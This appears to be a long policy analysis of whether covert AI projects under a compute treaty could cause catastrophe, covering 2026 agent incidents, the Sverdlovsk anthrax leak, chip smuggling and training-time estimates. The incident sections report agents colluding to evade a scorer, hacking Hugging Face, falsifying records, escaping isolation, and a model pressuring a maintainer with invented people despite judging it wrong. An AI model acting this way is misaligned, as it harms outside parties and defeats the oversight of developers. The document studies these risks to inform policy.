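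This seems right about the precision of the estimates, but it does not show that p is small, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to have proved that. Their reassurance also depends on conditions that a covert project would lack. Customers, regulators and insurers press an open company to prove its product on small tasks first, and they find out when it fails. A secret project has a sponsor who wants results and may have a military use in mind from the beginning. A system has very little power while it is locked in a secret building, as the sceptics could answer, but the sponsor presumably wants to use it.

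### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 provided the first detailed evidence of advanced AI systems acting outside their instructions against real targets. Both involved AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands and using software, with little human guidance.

The larger incident began on 7 July, when OpenAI started testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. By mistake, many received unsolvable exercises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, a nonprofit that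 evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages through a piece of shared software, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had never switched this check on, but the agents tried to learn how the scorer worked so they could get around it. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but would give the others information. On 11 July, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, hoping to find clues about the scorer there, and gained access to its internal systems.

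Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because it might help the group. This makes the episode harder to dismiss as confusion. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part soon after the attack began. At least one refused, describing the attack in its reasoning as malicious activity that it should avoid. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained falsified entries, though the falsified entries they noticed were small tests. Greenblatt's own summary (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer, and that an unreleased OpenAI model did most of the work.

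Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not known its agents were attacking anyone. The attack ended around 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access.

The investigation had narrow terms. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts to read, so they delegated much of the reading to AI. They could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report, and its agreement with them excluded the questions that bear most directly on p, such as whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Some readers on the forum LessWrong objected to calling *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* independent. Others replied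 that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to see more data. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot".

### The British test of Mythos 5

The other incident came to light on 28 July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its staff were comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents try to break into them. To measure the models' full abilities, they had given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking.

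UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These came from nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant.

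The agents had been doing this since 25 July. AISI noticed when its security team spotted unusual internet traffic, and within an hour it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

Mythos 5 often wrote in its reasoning that it was attacking a simulation. To test whether it believed this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the moment before the attack, this time with a simulated internet. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. As they added more evidence, Mythos 5 became more likely to say, when asked directly, that an attack would hurt a real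 person and was out of bounds, but its behaviour did not change. With 16 such edits, it still attacked in every sample they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had rewarded the model so strongly for finishing tasks that its reasoning drifted towards whatever conclusion let it continue. They call this motivated reasoning and admit that their evidence for the cause is indirect. For safety testing, the cause matters less than the gap between the model's answers and its actions. A developer who judged Mythos 5 by asking it which actions were wrong would have been falsely reassured.

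The researchers then ran eight models through 100 similar invented scenarios. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and its older GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3 per cent and none of their runs. This may reflect rapid improvement, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to remark that someone might be testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models behaved better or were just better at guessing that they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra's bad behaviour was also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its commands were fake, and it might act differently if it thought the consequences were real.

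### How far the incidents bear on catastrophe

In both incidents, people could still stop the agents once they knew what was happening, so neither was a loss of control in the sense used here. The agents were trying to pass an exercise, not to gain power or keep themselves running, and the hacking tests they were working on encouraged them to look for unorthodox ways in. Most of AISI's runs went as planned. These models were also presumably below the danger threshold, whereas p concerns systems above it.

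Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives some idea of how rare such events were at one company. Its staff searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real outside system, all during hacking tests, and nothing else as serious. These figures don't give an accident rate, because most of those runs probably gave the model neither a reason nor an opportunity to attack anyone.

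The incidents bear on only the first of three steps that must all happen for a project to end in catastrophe: its system acts seriously against its developers' wishes, the developers fail to stop it, and everyone else fails to contain the damage. Suppose, for illustration, that the first step has a 50 per cent chance of happening, the second a 25 per cent chance if the first happens, and the third a 40 per cent chance if the first two happen. Multiplying these gives a p of 5 per cent.

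The incidents make it harder to argue that the first number is near zero, as a sceptic could reasonably have done before 2026 because models from leading companies did more or less what people asked. They also suggest that the second number is not negligible even in well-funded organisations, since OpenAI's agents attacked another company for days without OpenAI's knowledge. They are much weaker evidence about the third, because ordinary precautions were enough to stop these agents, and nobody has tested such precautions against a system far more capable than the people defending against it.

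### What secrecy adds

A covert project would differ from OpenAI or AISI at each of these steps, and the differences do not all point the same way.

A secret AI project would have fewer people looking for mistakes. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay on how a company might hide very rapid progress in AI, explains how leaders could limit what their staff know. They could divide workers into teams that see only part of the project, use AI to watch for leaks, and replace many junior researchers with AI systems, whose memories they can erase and whose every message they can read. The essay describes such a project as somewhat unlikely and focuses on the exclusion of outsiders from important decisions. But the same measures would also make the project less safe, because engineers who see only one part of a system may miss warning signs in another, and workers who fear the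 security department may not report the ones they notice.

Relying on AI workers is also risky because they may misjudge other AIs' conduct, as the Hugging Face investigators found. They used one of OpenAI's models to read the transcripts. In one case its write-up played down an agent's plainly deceptive conduct, and a second AI reviewer then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that either had done this intentionally. In an open company, outsiders can at least question the arrangement, and commenters on LessWrong asked why the investigators had not used models from other developers. A covert project might find it hard to use those models without revealing what it was working on.

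A covert project would also lose the benefit of outside evaluation. AISI, not Anthropic, caught Mythos 5 attacking the software maintainer. Even preparing for an outside review can uncover incidents. Anthropic's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four break-ins, and its staff came across the overlooked records in August while assembling material to share with METR. Publication then let others learn from the mistakes. AISI said it disclosed its own incident partly so that other testers could adjust. The sponsor of a covert project could read these reports but would never publish its own.

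How much a secret project would rush is harder to judge. A government that expects inspectors to find its project within two years has a reason to skip slow tests, while one that feels safe from discovery might take more time than a company under pressure from competitors and investors. The pressure to rush probably depends on how good the monitoring is. Better monitoring catches more projects but may make the remaining ones more reckless.

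On the other hand, a covert project has strong reasons to stay small and isolated. Any connection to the outside world might expose it. AISI's agents could reach real people because AISI had connected them to the internet, so that incident would not have happened in a project with no outside connection. A covert project would also not have millions of customers and would probably run fewer copies of its system.

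The incidents of 2026 show that a developer can try to isolate a system and fail. OpenAI's agents got round their isolation through software they were allowed to use for installing ordinary tools. In Anthropic's four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. A government with experience of guarding classified networks might do better, but it would still have to let the system's results out of the building at some point for the system to be of much use.

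In the illustrative chain, suppose that secrecy raises the chance that the developers fail to stop their system, from 25 to 40 per cent, and the chance that containment fails, from 40 to 50 per cent, because other governments learn of the danger late. Then p doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. If tight isolation instead cuts the developers' chance of failure to 10 per cent and leaves containment as it was, p falls to 2 per cent. No one has measured any of these effects. Most of the reasons above suggest that secrecy makes an accident more likely, but a disciplined covert project could be safer than a careless open one.

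### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

A covert treaty violation has killed people by accident before. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people. Four years earlier the Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing germ weapons, but the laboratory was part of a large secret programme to make them. The convention provided for no inspections, and Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that it failed to detect the programme, which defectors revealed.

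One of those defectors, Ken Alibek, gave the fullest account of the cause in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). He had not been in Sverdlovsk and was repeating what colleagues told him. In his version, a technician removed a clogged filter from the exhaust of a spore-drying machine and left a note for the supervisor, who failed to record the removal in the logbook. The next shift found nothing in the log and started the machine. Some hours later a worker noticed the missing filter, and the staff fitted a new one. The laboratory's commander informed the military but not the city.

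People began falling ill within days, at first with what looked like influenza or pneumonia. Investigators later identified 77 patients, of whom 66 died. Officials told the public that the cause was meat from infected animals. Health workers distributed antibiotics and vaccinated tens of thousands of residents, but the authorities also spent effort confiscating meat and killing stray dogs, which could not help people who had already inhaled spores. The KGB seized hospital records, but Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, two local pathologists who had carried out many of the autopsies, kept tissue samples and notes against orders, at some risk to themselves.

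Word of the outbreak reached the West through the émigré press within about a year, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet diplomats repeated the story about the meat. In 1988 a group of Soviet doctors presented it in detail in America, and several Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. In May 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin finally acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak. He had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk when it happened.

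Meselson then took a team to the city, and *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) established what had happened. Interviews with survivors and victims' families showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip running about four kilometres south from Compound 19 during the day on Monday 2 April. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day. The pathologists' samples confirmed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores.

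This history quite strongly supports the worry that the sponsor of a covert AI project would hide an accident. The Soviet government hid its accident from doctors, its own citizens and the other parties to the treaty because an honest account would have exposed the violation. It kept up the false explanation for 13 years and did not close the programme. If a covert AI project lost control of its system, its sponsor would have the same motive to deny it in the early hours, when other governments would most need to know.

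The case is much weaker evidence that secrecy causes accidents. Lawful laboratories have also released dangerous germs, and a worker in an open one could forget to record a missing filter. Showing that secrecy raised the risk would require comparing accident rates in secret and open laboratories, but secret ones do not publish theirs. Anthrax also hardly ever spreads between people, so the outbreak ended by itself. The harm fell almost entirely on the country that broke the treaty, whereas the argument about AI concerns accidents that could reach everyone.

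### The calculation on igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs, took the risk of a global accident seriously. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to set off more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the discussions, thought the danger grave enough to travel across the country and consult Arthur Compton in person. Hans Bethe, another of the physicists, soon found reasons to think such a reaction practically impossible.

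The calculation compares the energy that fusion adds to the heated air with the energy that radiation carries away. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the result in a classified report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They deliberately assumed that nitrogen reacted far more readily than they thought likely, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. At the narrowest margin, losses were about 1.6 times gains, at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could reach. An effect they had left out of that ratio would have widened the margin. Nevertheless, they thought the subject deserved more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

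So a secret project can still examine its worst possible accident. The Manhattan Project had some of the best physicists alive, and they could argue freely with one another. But only the project's own members checked the calculation and decided how much risk to accept. Compton gave the limit of three in a million in a 1959 interview, and Bethe later disputed that the project had ever used such a number.

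The same weapons programme made a serious mistake of the kind that the ignition study avoided. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

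Developers of advanced AI are in a worse position than either group of physicists. Konopinski and colleagues could list the reactions that mattered and assume pessimistic values for anything they had not measured. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate whether a trained model will keep obeying them once it is more capable than they are. The leaders of a covert project would have to judge that for themselves, and the most optimistic governments are the most likely to go ahead.

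## How small a covert project could be dangerous?

Every estimate of p assumes a project that has passed the danger threshold, and a project with too little hardware would never reach it. If monitors could be confident that any project they missed was too small to be dangerous, a government could tolerate hidden AI work much as it once tolerated a few hidden missiles. Some projects must be that small, since nobody could train a world-threatening system on one laptop with anything like today's methods. But a treaty can rely on a safe size limit only while that limit is larger than any project a cheater could hide.

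### The treaty limit and the leftover chips

Scher and colleagues propose a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and supervision to train models with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could train without restrictions below that range. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took roughly four and five times the upper limit to train.

Governments would enforce the limits mainly by tracking AI chips, but they would miss some. Chips are usually counted in H100-equivalents (H100e), each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, which costs about $40,000. Aaron Scher, in a post for MIRI, expected monitors to find the vast majority of existing chips and practically all new ones, and guessed that they would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e. Some owners would have hidden chips before the agreement took effect, and others might buy gaming chips in bulk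 and modify them. Scher thought the total was hard to predict but probably too low to be a major concern.

Scher presented this range only as a guess, and it spans a factor of 50, so it is a weak basis for a treaty. It also covers every unmonitored chip in the countries that had joined. A single project would control only some of those chips, unless one government had hidden nearly all of them.

Ordinary computers would add little to a covert project's computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could use in secret. The largest successful training run on widely separated machines had reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that used AI chips.

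### How long the training would take

Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40 per cent of an H100's advertised speed, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Ten thousand of them do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. The same division gives the other times below.

| Chips (H100e) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁸ FLOP |
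|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 50,000 years |
| 100 | 290 days | 79 years | 7,900 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 500,000 | 83 minutes | 6 days | 19 months |

These are the minimum times for a project whose chips all sit in one well-connected cluster, never break down and work on a single training run that succeeds at the first attempt. A real project would use much of its computing power on experiments and failed runs.

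Even so, the treaty limit would be easy to break. A hundred chips, costing about $4 million, could exceed it in ten months, and no monitoring system could be guaranteed to find every such group worldwide.

Breaking the limit would not by itself be a catastrophe. A developer who secretly trained a model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using the methods of 2025, would probably end up with something weaker than DeepSeek-R1. Negotiators choose the treaty limit, and Scher and colleagues put it well below where they expect the danger to start, to leave room for error. The actual danger threshold depends on the AI systems themselves, and nobody yet knows where it is. A project could exceed the limit many times over and stay below the threshold, though one with good enough methods could also pass the threshold while keeping to the limit.

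The table can also be used to estimate how large a project could be and still be harmless. One H100e running for a year does about 1.26 × 10²² useful operations. If a system needs C FLOP of training to reach the danger threshold, a project willing to train for a year needs C ÷ (1.26 × 10²²) chips. For a C of 10²⁸, that is about 790,000 chips, which is above Scher's range. For a C of 10²⁶, it is about 8,000, which is below the range. Because nobody knows C, the leftover chips could be far more than a dangerous project needs or well short of it.

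Experience gives a weak lower bound on C. The most heavily trained models of 2025 had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and none caused a disaster, so C was presumably higher than that with the methods of the time. No one knows how much higher, and methods have improved since.

### What smuggling shows about hidden chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for several years, and the smuggling that followed gives some idea of how many chips can evade such controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. If the median is right, more than half of the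 smuggled computing power does not appear in those records.

That median is higher than the top of Scher's range, and it covers only one country. The comparison is a little unfair to Scher, because export controls are much weaker than the system in the draft treaty. They depend heavily on sellers checking their customers, and American inspectors can't enter Chinese data centres to count chips. Under a treaty, China would have agreed to declare its chips, including smuggled ones, and would face inspections if it failed to declare them.

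On the other hand, a government that wanted a secret reserve could start with chips whose paperwork was already false. Suppose inspectors found nine-tenths of the 660,000 smuggled chips. If one project held all of the remaining 66,000, it could do 10²⁶ FLOP of training in about six weeks, though 10²⁸ would take 12 years. Smuggling on this scale does not refute Scher's guess, but it makes the upper end of the range look more realistic than the lower end.

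### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed attempt to work out what a hidden project could achieve. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is built around a proposal called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. A supplement models what would happen if one side cheated.

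The modellers assume that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and the United States' enforcement are competent. They estimate, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. Their median estimate of the hidden capacity is about 1.5 million H100e, before accounting for later discovery. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the covert project is smaller, with about 500,000 H100e, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

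Other accounts of the plan give similar figures for different quantities. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, monitors would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent hidden, slightly more than the top of the modellers' range. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures team, estimated that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The other 1 per cent would include the chips of universities and small firms with nothing to hide.

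All of these amounts are large in absolute terms, though they look tiny as a share of the world's chips. The median of 1.5 million H100e is three times the top of Scher's range, and on the same assumptions as before, that many chips could do 10²⁸ FLOP of training in a little over six months.

*Introducing Plan A* nevertheless estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. One reader of the scenario calculated that the covert project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in 2044. The modellers put the chance that such a project would reach the level of top experts undetected before 2040 at about 10 per cent, and the chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then at about 50 per cent.

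A project that could do such a large training run in six months would still need a decade because it would first have to work out what to train. AI companies use much of their computing power to test ideas, and in the scenario about half of the world's chips in 2029 are used for research and development. The modellers treat computing power for this work as a main driver of progress, and they estimate that a covert project would have about a thirtieth as much of it as the leading companies had before the deal.

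Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, quotes a rule of thumb from the same modellers that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By the same rule, a covert project with a thirtieth of a leading company's computing power would progress about 11 times more slowly (5 raised to the power log₁₀ 30), so work that would have taken the company one year would take the project about 11. This rough reconstruction is much simpler than the model itself, but it gives about the right delay.

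The estimated 11-year delay could easily shrink. It would fall to five years if the covert project had a tenth of a leading company's computing power instead of a thirtieth. Even with a thirtieth, the delay would be about five years if ten times the computing power made progress only three times as fast, because having few chips would then matter less. Nobody has been able to measure how much computing power speeds up progress when AI systems do their own research.

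The forecast also depends on what happens in the lawful projects. Plan A holds back progress in methods and has most lawful progress come from adding chips, because a cheater could copy new methods but not extra chips. It also assumes that monitors would notice if someone used the expert-level AI in lawful data centres to help a hidden project. The deal has to come early enough, too. In the scenario, it starts about a year before AI can take over programming from people, and the modellers worry much more about covert projects if governments wait until AI is already speeding up its own development.

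### Doubts about the long delay

The reader who calculated the dates of 2043 and 2044 found them baffling. In the version of the scenario without a deal, companies reach superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the deal would have stopped them. The reader asked, in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, why a covert project would need more than ten years to do that year of work. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, so the cheaters would have access to almost every new idea. The modellers replied that the cheaters would still have far fewer chips, and that one of the main reasons for getting progress from chips was to limit such leaks.

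That answer holds only if better methods cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Forethought points out that Plan A would let companies research and publish new methods while an international body decided which were too dangerous to use. The banned methods would accumulate in public, and anyone willing to break the rules could use them to gain a large advantage almost at once. Davidson had in mind a big company or government abandoning the deal, but a covert project could also use the published methods.

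In the *AI 2040* scenario, researchers get close to continual learning, meaning AI that keeps learning while it works and needs relatively little data. *AI 2040* acknowledges that this breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to any covert projects. Davidson suggests reducing leaks to such projects by favouring methods that work only on a very large scale, or by designing software to run well only on the hardware in lawful data centres.

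A more radical worry is that someone will find a method so efficient that a few chips are enough to build a dangerous AI. By one rough estimate, a human brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the top speed of a single H100. If the brain's way of learning could be copied in software, even the low end of Scher's range would be equivalent to thousands of brains. Another reader of Plan A thought researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm that could make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and objected that the plan did not restrict sharing such research.

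The modellers think this unlikely, because people have long considered brain-like designs without success, and sudden leaps that need little computing power have been rare. That argument is reasonable for any given year but less reassuring for an agreement that has to last for decades. If such a leap happened, counting chips would no longer offer much protection.

Most of this debate concerns how soon a covert project could win, but an accident might come earlier. Plan A lets lawful developers build AI at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, but only under heavy guard. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything the AI did, and guards would search people entering and leaving for storage devices. The planners do not rely on the AI being trustworthy. A covert project that built the same kind of system would have only the precautions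 its leaders chose to take.

The accident argument may therefore depend more on when the cheaters match top experts than on when they reach superintelligence. If expert-level AI is enough to cross the danger threshold, the chance that a secret project crosses it before 2040 is roughly the modellers' figure of about 10 per cent. With an illustrative p of 10 per cent, the chance of a catastrophe by this route would be about 1 per cent. If the threshold is below expert level, both the chance of crossing it and the resulting risk would be higher.

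### Why the harmless size shrinks

The size below which a covert project is harmless will probably fall after governments sign an agreement, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a system that needs training compute C today will need C ÷ gᵗ after t years, and the number of chips needed will fall in proportion.

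A treaty that restricted research would slow this down but not stop it. In the same discussion, someone from the AI Futures Project imagined a covert project with 100,000 chips in a world that had shut down AI development. In that scenario, the project improved its methods by a factor of 10 to 100 between 2030 and 2040, and was then a few years from fully automating AI research. That gain implies a g between about 1.26 and 1.58. If the danger threshold is 10²⁸ FLOP, about 790,000 chips could reach it in a year with today's methods. After ten years, it would take 79,000 chips at the slower rate of improvement and 7,900 at the faster one. The number of chips needed would therefore start well above Scher's whole range and end up within or below it.

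Hardware improves too. According to Astral Codex Ten, the price of computing power falls by about 30 per cent a year, which would make it 35 times cheaper after ten years. An agreement could keep new AI chips away from cheaters, but ordinary electronics are harder to control. At current growth rates, production of consumer hardware would double by the mid-2030s, and Plan A suggests that governments might then have to tax it or require designs that cannot train AI. *Introducing Plan A* says that a dangerous system may eventually need no more hardware than a university has. After that, neither side could trust a deal, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

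A covert project can also avoid most of the training by starting from a finished model. Training produces a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further. Suppose a system took 10²⁸ FLOP to build and would become dangerous with another 1 per cent of that computation. A project with 10,000 chips would need 79 years to build the system from nothing, but only 290 days to do the extra training if it had the weights.

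A covert project could use models whose developers have published the weights. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten expected such models to catch up within six to 12 months with American models that the government considered risky enough to restrict. Plan A would stop companies from publishing new weights from 2030, but would not try to recover existing copies. The project would have to steal anything more advanced. Plan A would guard against theft partly by giving data centres outside connections so slow that copying the weights through them would take decades. That would not help if a government had stolen the weights before the agreement began, as a careful cheater presumably would.

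AI that does AI research would remove another obstacle, the shortage of skilled people. Scher estimated in the MIRI post that the leading companies had about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred were critical, and guessed that losing the top 500 would slow progress in methods to about a third of its rate. As long as progress depends on so few people, a secret project has to recruit from a small group whose absence others would notice. When a reader suggested that drug cartels might buy up unwanted chips and build a superintelligence, MIRI replied partly by citing this scarcity of know-how. MIRI also pointed out that monitored chips would keep their value for lawful uses, so owners would have less reason to sell them to criminals.

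Scher was describing a time when people still did most AI research, and warned that verification would become harder once AI could do that research. That may soon change. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July 2026 that full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 was as likely as not. A covert project with a capable enough model could then use thousands of copies of it as research staff. The project would have to divide its chips between running the copies and testing their ideas, so computing power would still limit its speed.

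### Research on a handful of chips

Chip limits restrain AI research much less than they restrain training. The MIRI post cites an early study of recent advances in AI methods. Developers created and tested about two-thirds of these advances with less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and about two-thirds needed less than 10²² FLOP for their experiments. Scher concluded that even thorough chip controls would block only around a third of such advances.

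A laboratory with sixteen H100s, which cost about $640,000, would take 18 days to do 10²² FLOP. It would pose no danger by training a system itself, since it would need five years just to reach the treaty limit. But it could find a method that lets a larger project do with 10,000 chips what used to take 100,000. Unlike a hidden nuclear missile, a better method can spread to every project that hears about it, so the harm from a small research violation depends on who learns the result.

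This is a serious problem for any rule that treats violations as harmless below a certain number of chips. The evidence for it is still thin, as Scher acknowledges, and the study leaves out the important step of retesting ideas at larger scale. Developers need that step before relying on an idea, because many that succeed in small experiments fail in large models. One reader of Plan A estimated that about 90 per cent of progress in methods depends on scale, but did not explain how the figure was calculated. If that is anywhere near right, a 16-chip laboratory would produce many promising ideas but have no way of knowing which would work in large models.

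The draft treaty tries to take advantage of the need for large tests. Anyone training above 10²² FLOP on monitored chips would have to use methods from an approved list, so an outlaw researcher could not test a new method there without being noticed. But the rule would not stop tests on unmonitored chips. With 10,000 of those, a covert project could run a test of 10²² FLOP in 42 minutes and one of 10²⁴ in three days. The need for large tests is therefore a real obstacle for a project with dozens of chips, but much less so for one at the bottom of Scher's range. Even that project might struggle to check a method intended for 10²⁸ FLOP.

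### What keeps a hidden project small

Chips wear out and a covert project would find it hard to replace them, so Scher expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall over time, though he knew of no good estimate of how long they last. A reader of Plan A had the impression that most chips fail after about five years of use, and wondered whether the covert-project model accounted for this.

Suppose a fifth of a project's chips fail each year. Of 100,000 chips, about 10,700 would be left after ten years. If AI methods became ten times as efficient over that decade, the remaining chips could do about as much as the original 100,000 could at the start. If methods became a hundred times as efficient, the remaining chips could do more than ten times as much. Chip failures could therefore offset slow progress in methods but not fast progress. The project could also make its chips last longer by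 keeping some in storage, but it would do less research in the meantime.

The danger from a small project also depends on the world around it. The imagined project with 100,000 chips was set in a world where governments had dismantled the advanced chip industry. The person at the AI Futures Project who proposed this scenario argued that so many chips might give their owner a real strategic advantage there, but not much of one under Plan A. The reader who had raised chip failure replied that Plan A was more vulnerable, because the owner of a hidden AI smarter than any lawful one could use it to plan the seizure of part of a vast stock of data centres and robots. In the other world, the owner would have to build almost everything from scratch, and other countries would probably notice.

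A treaty that kept the world's stock of AI chips small could make covert projects more tempting and their accidents less severe. When chips are scarce, a secret cluster is more valuable to the government that owns it. But an escaped AI system would also have fewer chips to take over, which may raise the size at which a covert project becomes dangerous.

Over time, governments would know less about what a given number of chips could do, because they would have stopped finding out. The MIRI post discusses a remedy others had suggested, in which international authorities would run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they thought a cheater might have, to see how far it got. Scher was undecided. Sometimes the idea seemed as sensible as attacking one's own computer systems to find their weaknesses. But the project would have to build a system nobody could control to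 show that the leftover chips were enough to build one.

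## Would a government build an AI that endangers itself?

Hidden chips are dangerous only if a government uses them. If a secret project lost control of its AI system, the system could easily harm the sponsor's own networks, economy and people. Leaders who understood this might leave the chips idle, and inspectors would have much less to find. This is probably the best reason to worry less about small violations, but it depends on how leaders weigh a possible gain against a catastrophe that would harm them too.

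### How much risk a government would accept

Suppose that a secret project would bring a government a gain V if it succeeded and a loss L if it caused a catastrophe, both measured against keeping the agreement. If the probability of catastrophe is p and the project otherwise succeeds, its expected value is (1 − p)V − pL, which is positive whenever p is below V ÷ (V + L). If L is nine times V, the government builds the AI if it believes that p is below 10 per cent.

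A government that uses this formula counts only its own losses. If the world as a whole would lose ten times as much as the sponsor, someone who weighed everybody's losses would accept a p of at most 1 ÷ 91, or about 1.1 per cent. With these invented stakes, a project with a p of 5 per cent is a good bet for its sponsor but far too risky for the world. So even a government that judges the risk correctly and fears for its own safety may take risks that other countries would reject.

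The ratio of L to V also varies from one leader to another. Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million on the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. If he meant it, he thought that outcome was more than 300,000 times as bad as success was good. Leaders like that would need very little monitoring. A leader who expects to lose a war or be overthrown without the new weapon has much less to lose by gambling.

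Danger to its own citizens does not always restrain a government either. The Soviet Union ran an anthrax laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk. But a leak there could not kill the leaders in Moscow, whereas an AI takeover might.

### Frightened enough to sign, or frightened enough not to cheat?

In a debate about *AI 2040* on the forum LessWrong, the reader who had raised the problem of chip failures thought that any world with the political will for Plan A, or for dismantling the chip industry, would have little to fear from covert projects. The reader thought the United States and China would probably not want to attempt one, "because they are both genuinely afraid of AI", and could not see who else would be able to hide 100,000 chips. The reader also expected spies to expose such a project and other countries to bomb it, which is a reason to fear punishment rather than the AI itself.

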